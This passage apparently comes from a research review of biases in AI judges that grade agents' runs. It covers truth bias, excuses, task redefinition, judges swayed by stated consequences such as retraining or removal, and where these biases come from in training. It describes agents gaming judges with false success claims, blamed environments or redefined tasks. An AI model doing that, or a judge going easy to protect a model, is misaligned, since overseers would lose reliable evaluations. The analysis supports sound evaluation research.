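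The mix of true and false statements can also reverse the ranking of two judges. At the rates in the table for the neutral prompt, if nine out of ten reviews were genuine, GPT-4.1 would be right about 90% of the time and o3 73%. If nine out of ten were fake, GPT-4.1 would be right 19% of the time and o3 61%. A judge that seems reliable when grading a strong agent could therefore do badly on a weak agent that reports success just as often.

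### Models that suspect too much

People usually err towards belief, a tendency called truth bias. The term doesn't fit the models' error well, because in some settings they err strongly towards disbelief.

In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge whether people in recordings were telling the truth. The model judged 71.7% of speakers truthful when they described their feelings about friends, but it judged more than three-quarters of students who denied cheating to be liars. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, an article from Michigan State University (Higley, 2025), reports that in one of the experiments the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. These rates imply a d′ of about 0.2, so the model was about as bad as the average person at telling lies from truths. They also imply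 a criterion of nearly +1, which means the model was biased towards judging speakers to be lying, whereas people tend to believe them.

The model was so biased towards answering "lie" that its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic, with most speakers honest. People judge these interviews correctly more than 70% of the time. Levine reports never having seen such a bias in data from people.

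*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) reports a larger experiment with four models, including newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models judged 700 statements after being given the core principles of one of seven theories of deception. In half of the 39,200 judgements, the model also received relevant passages from the theory's literature. Accuracy was about 54.5% with or without the passages.

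The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but a very large effect on leniency. The share of statements judged truthful ranged from 32.2%, when the model had a theory that associates honesty with checkable details, to 88.1%, when it had truth-default theory. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for answering when a statement offered little evidence, but did not help them find more.

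The overall averages, 54.6% correct and 58.3% judged truthful, are very close to Bond and DePaulo's figures for people, but the resemblance may be a coincidence. Every prompt included one of the seven theories, and a different selection of theories would have given a different average. Because the experiment did not measure the models without a theory, the averages do not establish that newer models have acquired a human level of truth bias.

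Step-by-step reasoning can also reverse the bias. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, collected arguments from people defending either what they believed or the opposite. With a simple prompt, language models classified most arguments as truthful, and larger models had the same tendency. Asking for step-by-step reasoning introduced a bias towards "deceptive" instead. The models performed near chance on these arguments, so the reasoning seems to have changed which way they guessed.

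These results are hard to reconcile with the inheritance view. Learning from trusting people could explain the high acceptance rates in Markowitz and Hancock's study, but not why a model trained on human writing would judge most honest students to be lying. Defenders of the view could reply that the model learned a human association between interrogation and guilt, but that would be a stereotype about a situation rather than a general tendency to believe. The trust view better explains the variation between settings, but a model that rejects four out of five honest denials isn't weighing testimony well.

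### Claims that the record can check

Text alone may contain too little evidence for anyone to detect lies reliably. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies automatically. The classifiers averaged 74.4% accuracy, and large language models had not improved on this, with o3 reaching 74.5% in its best condition. These figures may overstate how well the systems detect lies, because only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. The hotel reviews that Barkett and colleagues used have a related weakness. Velutharambath and colleagues explain that the genuine reviews came from real sources, while the researchers who built the collection commissioned the fake ones separately. A model could do well by using other differences between the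 two groups of writers.

A judge grading an agent's run, however, has to decide whether a step succeeded, which depends on what happened on the website or in the file. Whether the agent is lying depends on what it represents as true when it writes the claim, if that description applies to agents at all. An agent could sincerely report a success that never happened, and a judge that correctly classified the report as sincere would still be wrong to pass the run. Velutharambath and colleagues found that models often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty. That was a mistake in their experiment, where people sometimes argued insincerely for true statements, but a judge of agents does need to assess factual correctness.

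People detect lies much better when they can check what a speaker says. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) advises interviewers to ignore a speaker's manner, investigate before the interview, and compare each verifiable detail with what they already know. Checking is unusually easy with a trajectory, which often shows what the agent saw and did beside its claims. A judge can compare the two without any skill in detecting lies.

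Truth bias therefore describes some of a judge's errors better than others. The comparison is fair when the trajectory contains no evidence about a step and the judge accepts the agent's word, because the judge is then in roughly the same position as Bond and DePaulo's participants. The human experiments give much weaker support for the term when the record contradicts the claim. In truth-default theory, conflicting evidence should trigger suspicion. A judge that passes the run anyway may have missed the contradiction in a long record, or may have found it and still deferred to the agent. Both errors differ from believing a stranger one knows nothing about.

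To tell these cases apart, researchers could insert the same claim of success into trajectories where the record confirms it, contradicts it or doesn't bear on it. Each of the three groups would need both successful and failed runs, since a step can work in a run that later fails. The judge should also be able to answer "cannot tell". If the claim changed verdicts only where the record didn't bear on it, the judge would be behaving much as people do when they have nothing to check a claim against. If it changed verdicts just as often where the record contradicted it, the term "truth bias" would understate the problem, because the judge would be ignoring evidence that most people would use.

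## Whether blaming the environment and reframing the goal fit their human names

An agent can affect a judge through its reasoning text without claiming success. It may blame a failure on something outside its control, such as a slow website, or redefine the task so that whatever it did seems to be enough. *Gaming the Judge* compares blaming the environment to self-serving bias in people, and task redefinition to framing effects. Both analogies fit badly, and in each case other research on people comes closer to describing what a lenient judge does.

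### The excuse-maker's bias

A student who passes an exam may credit her intelligence, a cause that lies within her, will last and will help in other subjects. If she fails, she may blame a badly worded question, which lies outside her and affects nothing else. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, define self-serving bias as the tendency to explain good events by causes that are more internal, stable and global than the causes given for bad ones. The bias is weaker in Eastern cultures than in Western ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases* (2019) found that in organised sport it varied with sex, level of performance and region.

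A judge grading another model's run has no failure of its own to excuse. If an assessor does share responsibility for a failure, self-serving bias should make them less willing to accept that the environment was to blame. For example, a supervisor who agreed that the software was at fault might have to explain who chose it. According to *Why'd She Do That?*, a UNC School of Government blog post for managers, employees tend to blame their failures on circumstances, while supervisors tend to blame the employees.

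### How observers weigh circumstances

Correspondence bias is psychologists' name for the common tendency to infer lasting traits from behaviour that the situation fully explains. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, compare a person to a balloon. If a balloon rises on a windy day, we can't conclude that it contains helium, because the wind may have lifted it. By the same logic, known as the discounting principle, observers should not attribute behaviour to a trait when another plausible cause is present.

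People often accept this principle and then break it. Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz ran a mock game show in which they arbitrarily assigned participants to be quizmasters or contestants. The quizmasters wrote questions from their own obscure knowledge, and the contestants usually couldn't answer them. Observers concluded that the quizmasters were brighter, although the contestants had a much harder job.

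Gilbert and Malone argue that correspondence bias is really several errors with different causes. One cause is that observers often don't know about the situation, since nobody can see a parental threat or the pressure of an audience. Another is that observers know about the situation but underestimate its power. Excuses should help with the first cause, because they tell observers about a constraint they might otherwise miss. *Correspondence Bias*, a later paper, supports this idea. Its participants had trouble separating a fund's performance from the market's when they chose investments, but those most prone to the error did better when information about the situation was easier to process.

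Knowing about a constraint doesn't always remove the bias, though. Jones and Harris gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro and told some of them that a debate coach had assigned the writer's side. These students still thought the writer partly believed the essay, but they drew a much weaker conclusion than when the writer had chosen freely.

An AI judge with this human error would give excuses too little weight. If a broken website had really stopped an agent, the judge would underrate the agent's ability. A judge that becomes more generous because of an invented excuse makes nearly the opposite mistake, so by this comparison it departs from the human pattern.

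The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the students in Jones and Harris's study learned about the coach from an experimenter, whom they had little reason to doubt. An agent, however, benefits if the judge accepts its excuse, so the judge must decide whether the excuse is true before deciding how much it explains. Second, correspondence bias concerns what an observer infers about a person, whereas a pass-or-fail judge has to decide whether the task is complete. If a website rejects every payment, the agent may be competent, but it still hasn't made the booking.

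### When people accept excuses

The best-known evidence against a general tendency to blame the person is Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 published studies. It tested the actor–observer asymmetry, the claim that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. After Malle corrected for possible publication bias, the average effect was zero, although textbooks had presented the asymmetry as well established.

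Malle's average of zero combines opposite results for good and bad events. The predicted asymmetry appeared for bad events and reversed for good ones. A failed run is a bad event, so Malle's results still suggest that an outside observer will blame circumstances less than the person who failed does. The average also doesn't refute the experiments on essays and quizzes, because it measures how actors' and observers' explanations differ, not whether either are correct. Both groups could give the same explanations and be wrong.

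Observers can also give circumstances too much weight. Gilbert and Malone describe an experiment by Strickland in which participants gave a watchful supervisor too much credit for an employee's honest work, and so underestimated the employee's honesty. A human-like judge could therefore give circumstances too little or too much weight, depending on the situation.

Research on excuses gives more direct evidence that they work. The social psychologist Barry Schlenker told Arditti and Skirble, who present a radio feature about language, that excuses "try to diminish personal responsibility". *Accounting for Untoward Managerial Actions* (Tata, 1996) examines how employees react when a manager refuses a request and explains why. The explanations affected employees' anger and disapproval, apparently by changing how fair they thought the refusal was and how responsible they held the manager.

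People who make excuses also seem to choose them with an audience in mind. In *Explaining Failures At Work*, American undergraduates described times they had explained away a shortcoming in a job. They had told the truth 45% of the time. They rated their false explanations as more believable than their true ones, and as more like what other people would say. The excuse-makers gave these ratings themselves, so the ratings show only what people expect a boss to believe.

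Most of this research is about blame. A manager may forgive an employee for missing a deadline without believing that the employee met it. An AI judge that passes a failed run goes further, because the excuse has led it to report the failure as a success.

People sometimes do this too. In experiments on what philosophers call excuse validation, participants read about someone who had broken a rule through no fault of their own, and roughly half denied that the person had broken it. Suppose a driver exceeds the speed limit because the speedometer is faulty. The driver isn't to blame but has still exceeded the limit, and many people seem reluctant to say so. Participants probably denied that the rule was broken because "broke the rule" sounds like an accusation, and they didn't want to blame an innocent person.

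Excuse validation is therefore a better human parallel than self-serving bias, because it is an assessor's error about a question of fact. The causes may differ, however. An AI judge could respond to an excuse because it treats "fail" as blame, because it infers that the obstacle made the task impossible, or because the excuse distracts it from the missing result. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the judge whether the task was completed and, separately, whether the agent was at fault. If the excuse changed only the answer about fault, the judge would be handling excuses properly. If a judge answered both questions correctly but wrongly passed runs when limited to a single verdict, its error would closely resemble excuse validation.

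### What the study of 45 models measured

Knipper and colleagues test for what they call overattribution bias, which is related to correspondence bias. In a typical scenario, the user is interviewing a highly qualified candidate who seems irritable and disengaged. The model can advise asking whether something is wrong or conclude that the candidate is a poor fit. Choosing "poor fit" counts as biased because it treats a passing mood as part of the candidate's character.

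The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 such scenarios covering eight biases. They made 25 versions of each by changing details such as occupations and numbers, and wrote every version at five levels of detail, which produced 27,500 prompts. Many of the 45 models answered the prompts at several randomness settings, for a total of more than 2.8 million responses. The models replied in their own words, and a program worked out which option each had chosen by searching the text for the options and for positive or negative words near them.

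Average bias rates ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The range was wider for overattribution alone, from about 11% for GPT-4.1 to about 70% for Mistral-Nemo and Falcon3-3B. A model choosing at random between two options would give the biased answer half the time, so some of the middling scores may reflect confusion instead of a tendency to blame people.

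More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases. Availability bias, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, fell the most, by 14.9 percentage points. Overattribution got worse, by up to 8.8% according to Knipper and colleagues, but their average scores show a larger increase, from 33% biased answers with the least detailed prompts to 48% at the third level of detail. They suggest that the extra detail drew the models' attention to the parts of the scenario that can trigger the bias.

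AI judges won't necessarily be especially quick to blame agents just because a trajectory contains far more detail than any of these prompts. In the interview scenario, the candidate offers no excuse, so the model has to think of a possible explanation itself, whereas a judge reading an agent's excuse has to decide whether to believe it. The judge may also have a record to check, while the interviewer has only an impression. The interview question also has no correct answer to compare with the model's, because the scenario doesn't reveal whether the candidate really is a poor fit.

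A good score on this test might be a warning sign. The unbiased response to the irritable candidate is to consider what circumstances could explain the behaviour, and a judge with that habit could be more willing to accept that a website caused an agent's failure. GPT-4.1, the best model on overattribution, was also among the most trusting when Barkett and colleagues asked models to pick out fake hotel reviews. One model isn't enough to establish a connection, but researchers could test for one by giving the same models both the scenarios and a set of failed runs with excuses. If the models that resisted overattribution also passed more of the failed runs, the scenarios would be measuring generosity as much as good judgement.

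### Three kinds of framing

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Only 22% of a second group chose it when it was described as a programme under which 400 people would die. Both descriptions give the same outcome, so the wording alone reversed the majority's choice.

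Psychologists later applied the word "framing" to many other effects. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) sorts framing effects into three types. The disease problem is an example of risky choice framing, in which the wording changes how willing people are to gamble. In attribute framing, the wording describes one feature positively or negatively. For example, people rate minced beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" rather than "25% fat". Goal framing tries to persuade people by stressing either what they gain by doing something or what they lose by not doing it. In one experiment, a leaflet about breast self-examination was more persuasive when it described the risks of not examining oneself rather than the benefits of doing so.

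Attribute framing is the closest of these to grading, because people evaluate a single thing. An AI judge would show it if it rated a program higher after reading that it passed 90% of its tests than after reading that it failed 10%. Language models can make this sort of mistake. In an example from Knipper and colleagues, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as biased, because the first has an 89% success rate. Across the 45 models, between 44% and 53% of answers to the framing scenarios were biased, depending on the level of detail. o4-mini gave the fewest biased answers (6%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the most (87%).

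Task redefinition is none of the three, because it replaces the task with an easier one. Suppose that a courier who has to deliver a parcel finds the right street, goes home, and then describes the job as locating the address. There was no delivery for the courier to describe more favourably. Kahneman's test for whether a change of wording ought to matter is whether someone who saw both versions side by side would agree that they describe the same thing. Task redefinition fails this test because the courier's two versions describe different jobs, whereas both versions of the disease problem describe the same outcomes.

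Calling the error "framing" also makes it sound subtler than it is. A person can fall for attribute framing even while paying close attention, because a label like "75% lean" is true. An AI judge that accepts a redefined task has usually been given the original task in its instructions and has stopped applying it.

Kahneman's term "substitution" is a better name, because the judge assesses whether the agent found the street instead of whether it delivered the parcel. In Kahneman's examples the easier question comes to mind unprompted, while here the agent's text supplies it. Researchers could still test for substitution by asking the judge to state, along with its verdict, what the agent had to accomplish. Repeating the agent's version would suggest substitution, whereas a judge that stated the original task correctly and still passed the run would have made a different error.

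The sociologists Scott and Lyman also distinguished excuses from justifications. Blaming the environment is an excuse, because it admits that the result was bad but denies responsibility for it. Task redefinition is closer to a justification, which accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong, because it disputes the standard by which the work falls short. That dispute is sometimes fair, so accepting a redefinition is clearly an error only when the original task was clear. If a user asks an agent to "look into" hotels in Lisbon, it is unclear whether a list of three hotels is enough, and a judge should consider the agent's interpretation.

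### Telling a judge what its verdict will lead to

*Context Over Content* tested something closer to framing in the psychologists' sense. The researchers asked three language models to judge whether responses were safe or unsafe. The responses came from two sets of test questions about safety (HarmBench and WildGuard) and one about general quality (MT-Bench). They included plainly safe answers, subtly harmful ones, blatantly harmful ones and refusals. Each judge labelled every response under four conditions, for 18,240 judgements in total. In one condition, the researchers told the judge nothing about consequences. In the others, they told it that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that such models would be permanently removed from service, or that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

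The researchers expected judges to become more lenient when low scores meant retraining or removal, and stricter when high scores meant wide deployment. The table shows the results for the subtly harmful responses, where the effects were generally largest. A negative number means the judge labelled fewer responses unsafe.

| Collection and judge | Unsafe, no consequences stated | Change: retraining | Change: removal | Change: deployment |
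|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
| WildGuard, Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 34.9% | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.3% | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

The abstract gives the peak of 9.8 points, or about 15 responses out of 150, just after describing threats of retraining and removal, but the peak came from the promise of deployment. Retraining had a maximum effect of 7.1 points on HarmBench, and removal 5.3.

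The judges nearly always became more lenient on HarmBench, but the results on WildGuard were mixed. Across all four kinds of response, the judges became more lenient in 16 of the 36 comparisons, stricter in 13 and neither in 7. The paper reports average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two collections, but its detailed results give smaller averages, between 0.3 and 2.6 points. The judges still became lenient more often than strict, but the effect is less consistent than the paper suggests.

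The experiment also lacks a control with neutral added text. The judges in the three consequence conditions read a prominent notice that was missing from the baseline, so the notice might have affected them whatever it was about, like the neutral note in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment. A notice of the same length about, say, the date of the evaluation would have shown how much of the shift came from the stakes.

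Even if the stakes caused the shift, it isn't goal framing. A goal-framing experiment describes the same action and consequences in two ways, but being removed from service and being deployed to millions of users are different consequences. A proper test would state one rule, such as a minimum score for staying in service, and tell some judges that models above the minimum will stay and others that models below it will be removed. Any difference in verdicts would then be due to the wording.

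"Leniency" describes the HarmBench results better. When told about retraining, Qwen2.5-72B judged 92.7% of the plainly safe responses to be safe, up from 90.0%, and 67.3% of the subtly harmful ones, up from 61.3%. Its sensitivity, which measures how well it distinguished the two kinds of response, hardly changed, from 0.99 to 1.01. Its criterion moved from −0.78 to −0.95, which means it became readier to judge any response safe. Managers similarly tend to rate their staff more generously when the ratings will decide pay or promotion than when they are only for research.

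But the judges weren't generous to everything. When a model refused to answer one of MT-Bench's ordinary questions, DeepSeek-V3 labelled the refusal unsafe 55% of the time with no consequences stated, 64% of the time when low scores meant retraining and 66% when they meant removal. Qwen2.5-72B also became stricter with these refusals under both threats. A judge that wanted to spare the other model would have done the reverse. (Labelling a refusal "unsafe" is odd in any case, and the judges may have been using the label to mean "unhelpful".)

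Another possibility is that becoming more lenient is a reasonable response to the stakes. If a wrong "unsafe" verdict could help to shut down a good model, a judge should require stronger evidence before giving one. With the cost of each mistake included, the formula for the best criterion becomes

c = ln[(share of harmful responses × cost of approving one) ÷ (share of safe responses × cost of rejecting one)] ÷ d′.

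At a d′ of about 1, we would expect Qwen's shift of 0.17 if the penalty for rejecting a safe response had risen by nearly a fifth. That is a modest adjustment for a threat of compulsory retraining. The same reasoning does not explain the deployment result. Approving a harmful model does much more damage if millions of people will use it, so the judges should have become stricter, but on HarmBench all three approved more of the subtly harmful responses.

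*Context Over Content* also reports that DeepSeek-R1, the only judge whose written reasoning the researchers examined, never mentioned the consequences in 4,560 judgements. The researchers conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal the bias. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they searched for keywords, and their list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". A few of those words should have appeared by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. Finding none raises the possibility that the search wasn't working.

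Whether the shift counts as an error also depends on the judge's job. A laboratory technician who knows that a positive result will end an athlete's career should still report what the sample contains and leave the penalty to someone else. The judges in this experiment had a similar job, since they were asked only whether each response was safe. A judge who could decide what happens to a model would have good reason to consider the consequences.

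## Where the judges' reliance on cues comes from

A language model is trained in several stages before anyone uses it as a judge, and it could become sensitive to cues at any of them. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses (instruction tuning), and often on people's ratings as well. If AI judges inherited their biases from people, the biases must have entered through the pretraining text, the examples or the ratings. Most experiments that separate these stages tested how models make choices or answer questions, so they are indirect evidence about grading.

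### Pretraining and instruction tuning

The earlier evidence suggested that this reliance comes from instruction tuning. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions on three human biases: the certainty effect, in which people give up a higher expected payoff for a sure one; belief bias, in which people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows; and the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior third option changes people's choice between the first two. The bias score was how often a model gave a particular answer when the question contained something that triggers the bias in people, minus how often it gave that answer in a control question. A positive score means that the model leaned the same way as people, and a negative score means that it leaned the other way.

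In every model family, the fine-tuned versions scored higher for the certainty effect and belief bias, while the results for the decoy effect were mixed. The researchers concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies such biases. However, they mostly read the fine-tuned models' answers from the text the models wrote, and the pretrained models' answers from the probability of each option, so some of the difference may come from the method. By contrast, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites research by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive biases found in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

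In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) then asked whether fine-tuning creates biases or brings out ones that pretraining has already determined. They used two pretrained models with public instruction data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. First they fine-tuned each model on its own data three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Scores for individual biases varied somewhat from seed to seed. Next they swapped the two datasets and fine-tuned each pretrained model three more times, again varying the seed. They tested the resulting twelve models for 32 biases.

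Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model had more similar bias scores than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that pretraining influenced the biases more than the instruction data did. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is about 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly separate. It was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretrained model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

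The pretrained model therefore seems to matter more than the instruction data, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so models from different groups often had similar biases. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and pretraining text, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The result for Llama2 and Mistral is more useful here because their designs are more alike. A cleaner test would pretrain one architecture on two different bodies of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

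The table shows scores from both papers before and after fine-tuning. For valid arguments, a positive score means the model accepted those with believable conclusions more often than those about made-up things. For invalid arguments, it means the model rejected those with unbelievable conclusions more often than those about made-up things.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
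|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci, then DaVinci-003) | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| T5-11B | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.04 → −0.32 | 0.00 → 0.53 |

All the pretrained models scored close to zero, so these biases became visible only with fine-tuning. But on valid arguments, fine-tuning moved OLMo's score to −0.32 and T5's to +0.50. If both models had simply copied belief bias from human writing, both scores should have been positive.

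OLMo's two belief scores suggest an explanation. OLMo rejected arguments about real things more often than arguments about made-up things, both when the arguments were valid with believable conclusions and when they were invalid with unbelievable ones. Its scores may combine a general tendency to answer "invalid" when an argument is about real things with a human-like belief bias that is equally strong in both columns. If so, the general tendency lowers the first score and raises the second by the same amount, so their average estimates the belief bias. The average is about 0.1 for OLMo and 0.45 for T5. On these assumptions, OLMo has a slight human-like bias, hidden by a tendency to answer "invalid" that is about four times as strong. No well-known human bias explains that tendency.

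"Inherited from people" could still be true in a weaker sense. Both models must have learned from human writing that diamonds are gems, and without such knowledge neither could treat a believable conclusion differently from a meaningless one. How they used that knowledge depended on other things, such as their architecture and fine-tuning. But almost any error would count as inherited in this sense, because nearly everything a language model knows comes from human text. Showing that a bias originates in pretraining therefore does not show that the model got it from people.

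### Cues that point to a wrong answer

Two studies from 2026 looked at cues closer to those in grading, such as a user's remark favouring a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In July, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues reported in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that four of five pretrained models switched from a right answer to the cued one less than 5% as often as their fine-tuned versions did. They concluded that this weakness comes largely from training after pretraining.

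*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports that most pretrained models could hardly answer the questions correctly in a chat format, so testing them that way left few correct answers for a cue to change. When the researchers presented the questions as plain text, pretrained models often followed the cues. On questions that both the pretrained and fine-tuned versions answered correctly without a cue, fine-tuning made the model less likely to follow cues in four of six families.

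Fine-tuning did affect when the weakness appeared. After about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none of which contained cues, a pretrained Llama model followed cues in a chat at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples, so it didn't have to be taught to defer to the user. The final stage of training then increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. That stage rewards answers that a program can check, so human raters can't have caused the increase directly. The increase is hard to explain on the inheritance view, though the weakness was already present before that stage.

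*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared matched pretrained and fine-tuned models as annotators, a task closer to grading. The fine-tuned models were more biased on average but much more consistent. The paper calls this soft evidence because it did not vary pretraining and later training independently.

### Human ratings and reward models

People's ratings could pass on a bias if the raters respond to cues. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides in an assertive or a cautious tone. The raters saw the finished text but not the instructions about tone. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another rated overall quality and a third rated how assertive the text was. For comparison, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

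Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked some factual errors, but they overlooked more in assertive text and fewer in cautious text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in text written without instructions about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious text. EMBER's participants, who had a reference answer, showed no comparable effect. The crowdworkers had to judge the facts for themselves, as raters often do when developers collect preferences.

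The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own checks may not be perfectly neutral. Telling the model to sound cautious also changed more than its tone, raising the share of responses that refused the task from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers excluded these refusals from their main analysis. But the crowdworkers and researchers assessed the same kinds of text, so a difference in content alone would not explain why the gap between their assessments grew with assertiveness.

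Evidence that training on ratings makes models more assertive was preliminary. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B wrote more assertively than Command 52B. Both models had learned from human preferences, but only Llama 2 had been trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly writes new answers and receives rewards for them. The models also differed in developer, size and training data, so Hosking and colleagues called for a comparison of equivalent models. Even a clear result from that comparison would not show whether the training affects how models grade, because it would only measure their writing.

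Reward models are more directly linked to grading because developers use their scores in place of human ratings. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, so copying the raters' weaknesses can improve its predictions. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists biases that benchmarks for reward models test, including a preference for assertive language even when the confidence does not reflect correctness.

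Length is the best-documented example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that the answers people choose tend to be longer, and that training on ratings greatly amplifies this slight difference. This can happen without any additional preference for length. If raters prefer the longer of two answers 55% of the time, a reward model with no other clue to quality should score the longer answer slightly higher. If a developer then always keeps the answer with the higher score, the longer one will win every time. This may help explain how a model can be more biased than the people it learned from.

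Reward models can also acquire preferences that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested them, along with ordinary AI judges, on pairs of answers that differed in features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. The models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences, but the difference in sign is more important, because it means people slightly preferred answers without these features. The paper connects the models' preferences to differences between the chosen and rejected answers in the training data. A feature can be more common in chosen answers because it accompanies something raters value, even if they don't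 value the feature itself.

The ratings do not fully determine a reward model's preferences either. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score single words as answers to questions about what is best or worst in the world. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the question was about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favoured "Freedom". The pretrained Gemma and Llama models already differed in the same way, and the difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

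These were differences in values, and a judge's response to a confident tone may come from somewhere else. Still, Gemma and Llama both learned mainly from human writing. "Inherit" in the paper's title refers to what a reward model gets from its pretrained model. The experiment doesn't show that the pretrained model got it from a matching tendency in people.

### What changes inside a judge

Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes text. If a cue regularly changes these numbers in the same pattern, called a direction, researchers can add or remove that pattern, which is called steering, and see whether the verdict changes.

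In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI judges that scored answers from 1 to 10. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and added favourable and unfavourable versions of seven cues, including claims about what other reviewers thought. Across seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 to 0.94 points, while favourable ones had little effect on average.

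The term "bandwagon effect" fits one result badly. Adding a note that most reviewers disliked an answer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by an average of 1.56 points, but a note that most reviewers liked the answer also lowered it, by about 0.46 points. A judge that was just following the majority would have raised the score after the favorable note. If we treat the average of the two changes as the effect of having a note at all, a note lowered the score by about one point, and its content moved the score by only about half a point in either direction.

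Xu and colleagues then compared activations with and without each cue in three of the judges, using cases where the cue had clearly changed the score. For three unfavourable cues, adding the direction they found to a judge's activations on an ordinary answer lowered the score as the cue would have. Removing it when the cue was present brought the score almost back to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the result. The researchers claim that changing the activations in this direction is enough to change a score, but not that the cue normally works this way.

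The directions for different biases partly overlapped, but these judges had no single "bias direction". Steering with another bias's direction had less than half the effect of steering with the matching one, but about three to four times the effect of steering with a random direction. Part of the overlap might come from the cues' form, since several were notes attached to the answer.

The experiments in *CogBias* give weaker evidence. The researchers first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's activations whether a prompt contained a bias trigger. It was more than 99% accurate, but it was detecting an instruction that appeared only in the control prompts. They then put an instruction in both prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging the same shortcut. The probes were 97.8% accurate on average, but they may still have been detecting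 what the instruction recommended rather than the bias itself.

Steering with the resulting directions reduced biased answers by 26% to 32% in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but random directions also reduced them, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on another. Steering against the biases in probability and decision-making also lowered Qwen's performance on other tasks by 19 percentage points. Altering the activations can therefore change biased answers, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the researchers had located the biases. The directions in the two models were almost unrelated, and probes trained on one model performed at chance on the other.

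In multiple-choice experiments, Gupta and colleagues found in July that each cue had its own direction in a model's activations, even when two cues affected answers similarly. In October they found that, in three of five models, different cues relied on some of the same attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the one a model is processing. Resetting the same eight heads to their state without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers across four kinds of cue. Both findings can be true, because the same heads could carry different information for each cue. These heads played only a modest role when models answered in their own words, so they may matter less to a judge that writes a full assessment.

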